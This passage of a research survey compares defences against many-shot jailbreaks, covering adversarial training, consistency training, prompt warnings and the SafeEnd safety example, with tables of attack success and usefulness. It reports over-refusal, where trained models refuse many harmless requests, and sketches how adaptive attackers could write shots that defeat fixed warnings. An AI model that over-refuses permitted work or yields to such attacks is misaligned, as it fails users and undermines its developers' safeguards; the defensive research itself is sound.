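| Harmful requests and refusals, source used in training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 29% |
| Harmful requests and refusals, second source | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 15% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 70% | 11% |
| Unrelated harmless exchanges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 52% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 59% |
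| Real conversations with users | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 53% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 18% | 53% |

The judges preferred the trained model's refusals because it tailored them to the request, while the original model tended to give a stock sentence. In harmless conversations, they preferred the original by more than two to one. The difference seems to be mostly stylistic. For example, when asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the original wrote a detailed list and the trained model wrote two sentences.

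When the judges rated replies one at a time, they found no significant difference. On the real conversations, though, both judges rated the trained model somewhat lower: 88% appropriate versus 93% from one judge, and 69% versus 78% from the other. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would solve the problem. The model may also have picked up its new style from the training conversations, which it had not written.

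### Larger losses from other training

Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, the two defences that train a model on conversations with an attacker, and measured much broader losses on the same Llama model.

| Test | No defence | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on academic subjects) | 44.3 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 29.5 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
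| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 22.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Loong (several long documents) | 28.4 | 25.8 | 26.6 |
| LongBench v2 (long texts) | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Average | 33.9 | 31.3 | 32.1 |

Every score fell, and the same happened on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MUSE also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On Llama, the over-refusal rate rose from 9% to 28% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and from 8% to 17% on OKTest, which covers everyday questions. On Qwen, it rose from 19.3% to 25.6% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 11.6% on OKTest. Chen and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for MTSA.

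The two studies disagree less than they seem to. MUSE's loss of 0.5 points on MT-Bench is within the confidence interval that Ackerman and Panickssery found for their own model, and Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test mathematics or science. Chen and colleagues were also comparing MTSA and MUSE with their own method, and may not have tuned those two as carefully.

Fu and colleagues, who trained five models against adversarial suffixes, also report that the training made the models less useful. The trained models still won close to half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. But Davinci003 is a weak comparison for models released up to two years later, and these results don't show how much usefulness each model lost.

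### Why the side effects differ

More harmless data does not guarantee a smaller drop in usefulness. Fu and colleagues used 56 ordinary examples and 8 attacks in each training step, and weighted the safety loss at 0.2. MTSA used more harmless prompts than harmful goals. Both methods still made the models less useful, so the kind of harmless data and the kind of attack probably matter too.

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) show that the share of attack data can strongly affect over-refusal. They trained models on a mix of ordinary chat and refusals of harmful questions phrased in the past tense. The table gives the attack's success rate and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking OR-Bench requests that each model refused.

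| Model | Measure | No training | 5% attack data | 30% attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 42% | 21% | 3% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 28.9% | 50.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 51% | 47% | 0% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 12.9% | 38.8% | 98.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Attack success | 28% | 21% | 8% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 43.5% | 57.9% | 91.8% |

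Ackerman and Panickssery used the same Llama model and requests from the same part of OR-Bench. Attacks made up about 60% of their data, yet over-refusal fell. The type of attack may explain the difference. A harmful question in the past tense looks like an ordinary question about history, so a model that learns to refuse it may start refusing many similar questions. A many-shot attack is easy to tell from a single harmless request because it contains a long run of misbehaviour, so the model can learn to react to that run without changing its other behaviour.

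A fall in over-refusal can also mean that the model has become less likely to refuse in general, even when a request is harmful. When Park and colleagues put adversarial suffixes in the 30% mix instead, the Llama model refused only 2.3% of the harmless requests, but its refusals of truly toxic requests fell from 88.5% to 66.1%. Ackerman and Panickssery's model did not have this problem, since it refused plainly harmful requests at least as often as before.

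The harmless examples may need to resemble the attacks. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) deliberately left such examples out to compare methods in isolation. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to give the same answers to harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak as it had given to the plain requests. On one test set, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. They expect that adding such requests, with helpful answers, to the training data would fix this.

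They also tried a gentler method, which trained the model's internal activations to stay close to those for the plain request. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the first method, but the model answered more of the harmless look-alikes (88.3%, compared with 75.5%). Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest, because the test requests were all chosen to look suspicious.

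Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much. They also found that training on answers from an older model, instead of fresh answers from the model being trained, consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though the effect on over-refusal was mixed. A developer who trains on many-shot attacks could therefore have the current model write the safe endings and the harmless replies, which might also prevent the change of style that Ackerman and Panickssery saw.

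### Computing time

Fu and colleagues' training took 9 to 10 hours with 5-token suffixes, 12 to 14 hours with 20 tokens and 18 to 20 hours with 50. They had to find 1,000 suffixes, 8 for each of 125 training steps, and each search tried up to 9,600 candidates. Chen and colleagues reported training times of 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE.

Training on ready-made many-shot attacks needs no search for attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery used a single H100 GPU and don't report how long the training took, but the size of their dataset allows an estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. With 8 billion weights and at most 33 million tokens, that is at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of that speed it would finish in a little over an hour.

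Longer attacks would take longer to train on. If all 2,400 attacks filled Llama's real window of 128,000 tokens, training would take one or two days on one such chip, by the same calculation with an allowance for the extra work of attending to long texts. That is still a small expense for a company that trains its own models. The loss of quality and the work of testing for it are likely to matter more.

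### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A company that hosts a model can also change the prompt before the model reads it, without changing the weights. Anil and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, with attacks of 8 to 205 shots. In the first, they put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack, to give the model good examples to follow. At 205 shots, the success rate for deceptive content fell only from 61% to 54%.

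This is roughly the expected result if the model weighs the examples against each other. If a refusal counts as much as a harmful shot, 20 refusals cancel 20 shots and leave 185. A developer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of every attack.

The second method added a plain-language warning before and after the attack. The opening paragraph told the model that the next question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse, but also that the question might be harmless and that it should weigh the intent carefully. A short reminder after the attack told it to reply only if this didn't conflict with its principles. The attack's success rate at 205 shots fell to 2%, and the warning worked about as well on shorter attacks. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made Claude refuse harmless requests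 or answer them less well, and they call for tests of this.

The warning may have worked better because it told the model what to do, or because part of it came last. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the refusals appeared only at the beginning and the warning at both ends.

### One safety example at the end

SafeEnd, a defence by Chen and colleagues, adds one fixed exchange to every prompt, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The exchange goes after the user's real question, immediately before the model starts to write. The table shows how much this position can matter, comparing attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the exchange in different places, using requests from HarmBench.

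| Position of the safety example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Among the shots | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the question | 4.2% | 0% |

Placing the example at the end of the prompt reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5% on GPT-4o and 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked about equally well from 32 to 256 shots. Ten refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the rate on Llama only to 55.0%, which agrees with what Anil and colleagues found on Claude.

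The side effects were small. Llama's average score on the seven tests of usefulness fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. The example added about 0.05 seconds to the time taken to process a 64-shot prompt.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with their theory that shots act like temporary fine-tuning. They argue that the safety example pushes the representation of the harmful question back to where it was before the attack. But in models of this kind, a token's representation depends only on the text before it, so an example placed after the question can't change the question's representation. The theory also adds up the examples' contributions regardless of order, yet moving this one example changed the success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%. Both problems favour the simpler explanation that the model gives great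 weight to the most recent text.

Nobody appears to have compared SafeEnd or the warning with a model trained on many-shot attacks. SafeEnd did much better than MTSA and MUSE, but neither uses many-shot prompts in training. Ackerman and Panickssery's model gave inappropriate answers to at most 4% of the longest attacks with genuine tags, about the same as Llama with SafeEnd. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the similar rates don't show that the defences are equally good.

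### Attackers who know about the defence

None of these tests used a many-shot attack designed to defeat the defence. Ackerman and Panickssery built their test attacks the same way before and after training. Anil and colleagues added their warnings to ordinary many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues included Crescendo and X-Teaming, which adapt to the model's replies but were not designed using the knowledge that a particular example would appear at the end of the prompt. They call for future work on more adaptive attackers.

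An attacker who knows or guesses a fixed text could easily get around it by writing shots that teach the model to treat a warning or a refusal as part of the pattern and carry on. A trained model has no such text to discover, but an attacker can still search for shots, tags and layouts that work against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that, in general, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

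Tests on fixed attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested Irpan and colleagues' two methods on five reasoning models. Against an adaptive attacker, training on the model's outputs lost much of its effect, while training on its activations stopped nearly all attacks on most models. Irpan and colleagues had found output training much stronger when they tested against prepared jailbreaks. The 2026 paper also mixed 100 ordinary prompts into the training data. Both methods roughly preserved the models' usefulness, except that one model's accuracy collapsed on one test after output training.

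### Who can use each defence

Warnings, safety examples and input sanitisation all require control over what reaches the model, but not access to its weights. A company that runs a chatbot has this control, and so does a business that uses someone else's model through an API, because it can add text to its customers' messages before sending them on. Both can change the added text within minutes if it stops working.

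Some other defences avoid retraining by adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs, which only someone operating the model can do. In tests on three models, *TERM* (2026) resisted jailbreaks better than seven other defences of this type and caused fewer unnecessary refusals, though the tests were not specific to many-shot attacks.

Training happens once, while added text slows every request slightly. SafeEnd adds 0.05 seconds to each long prompt, so its total delay equals the training time of MUSE or MTSA after roughly 300,000 to 400,000 such prompts. A large service handles that many quickly, but the comparison leaves out the training's effect on quality, which also affects every request. Chen and colleagues themselves say that SafeEnd may not replace training where a developer needs stronger guarantees.

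Anyone who runs a model with public weights can leave out warnings, safety examples and input sanitisation. Training is most useful when a business downloads such a model and offers it to customers without adding safeguards. Those customers can send many-shot prompts but can't change the weights, so the model's only protection is whatever resistance the developer trained into it.
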